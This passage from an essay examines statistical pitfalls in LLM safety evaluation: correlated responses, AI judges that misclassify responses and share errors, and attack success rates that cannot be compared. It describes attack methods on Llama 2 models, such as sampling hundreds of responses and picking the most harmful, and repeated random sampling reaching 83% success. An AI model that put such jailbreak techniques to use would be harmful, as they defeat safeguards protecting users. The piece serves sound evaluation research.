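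The same issue arises when evaluators predict how many failures will occur in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. It uses 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 responses would predict behaviour on new prompts about as precisely as 178 independent responses.

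The paper describes its projection as a first-order approximation that assumes independence. The expected number of incidents is the same without that assumption, because averages add up even when events are related, but dependence changes how the incidents are spread over time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 queries produce ten incidents on average. A batch of that size will almost always have at least one incident if failures are independent, but if users share attacks that work, many batches could have none and a few could have hundreds.

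### When most flagged failures are false

Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of responses, and an AI judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of safe responses. Out of 10,000 responses, 50 are failures, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18%, are real failures. Counting every flag as a failure gives a rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

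Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If the true rate is α, the judge's sensitivity is TPR and its false-positive rate is FPR, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A team that knows both error rates can solve for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the numbers above, this correction gives the true rate of 0.5%. But if the team believes the false-positive rate is 1.5% when it is really 2%, the corrected estimate is 1.1%, more than twice the true rate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,900 human-labeled safe responses.

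When a judge's error rate depends on an attribute, it creates a false link between that attribute and failure. Suppose the system fails in 0.5% of responses in both English and Korean, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe English responses and 5% of safe Korean ones. The measured failure rates are then 1.4% for English and 5.4% for Korean. In a tree that includes the outcome, this difference appears as a link between language and failure.

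Judge errors can also link two attributes to each other in a tree fitted to flagged responses. Suppose half of the flags are real failures, of which 20% involve role-play and 20% are non-English, independently. The judge often misjudges both fiction and foreign languages, so each attribute occurs in 60% of the false flags, again independently. Each attribute then occurs in 40% of all flags. If the two were independent across all flags, 16% would have both, but 20% do. Whether a flag is real or false acts as a hidden common cause, and collecting more flags will not remove the link.

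Judges' error rates do differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They also show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly reports more failures for the first system and misses more for the second.

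Human labels on a random subset can correct these errors, but only if the subset includes responses that the judge passed. In the example with 244 flags, reviewing every flag would find the 45 real failures. The judge missed another five among the 9,756 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain none of the five 77% of the time. A sample of 500 with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.6% among unflagged responses, or 58 missed failures. Reviewing the flags removes the false positives, but the true overall failure rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1%. To correct estimates of the links between attributes, the team also needs enough labels for each value of those attributes.

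A second AI judge is a weaker check than a person, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often pairs of 18 language models got the same questions wrong than the difficulty of the questions would explain. They then had three of the models judge answers from the others. A judge's approval tended to be less reliable when the answer came from a model whose errors resembled its own, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 on one test of general knowledge. The study used questions with known answers, so its findings may not apply to judgements of harm.

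Kuai and colleagues also tried giving less weight to judges with shared errors. This raised accuracy from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting judges by their accuracy alone reached 88.1%. Knowing which judges share errors is useful as a warning, but using it to reweight them added little accuracy in this test.

### When are attack success rates comparable?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are often not a sound basis for claiming that one system is safer than another or that one attack is more effective. They say that for a comparison to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To meet the first condition, a team has to state what counts as success, which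 distribution of harmful goals it is testing, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries each goal gets.

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. For Generation Exploitation, Huang's team sampled 392 responses to each request under different settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, they generated one response. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two success rates measure different things.

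Repeated sampling alone can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same requests. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

Uneven sampling also distorts estimates of how often attributes occur together. Suppose every response has a 5% chance of failing, but a team samples ten responses to each role-play prompt and one to every other prompt. If the team counts a prompt as a failure when any response fails, about 40% of role-play prompts will count as failures, compared with 5% of the others. The team would find a strong link between role-play and failure that comes entirely from how it sampled and counted responses.

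Estimates also depend on the definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the ratios between models' failure rates changed under broader definitions of failure that included non-refusals or gibberish.

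I think the argument is right about most published comparisons, but a large measured difference can still be informative if the size of the judge's error is known. Suppose a judge catches at least 80% of real failures and wrongly flags at most 5% of safe responses. Then a measured rate of 60% implies a true rate of at least 58%, and a measured rate of 10% implies a true rate of at most 12.5%. No such calculation can correct a comparison between one try and 392 tries unless the team has kept the result of each try.

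If Chouldechova and colleagues are right, red-team data still have several uses. A confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way, whatever the mix of attempts, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use from their criticism. A team can also test which of two versions of a system better resists the same attacks, provided that both get the same number of tries and people have checked the judge on both. This comparison doesn't show which version is safer in ordinary use.

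Estimates that combine several campaigns are more fragile. For example, the 2% minimum for the developer's triple assumes that every campaign used the same definition of failure, the same number of tries and equally accurate judges. If the correct share for non-English role-play were 12% instead of 14%, the minimum would be zero, and only a transcript with all three attributes could show that the triple occurs.
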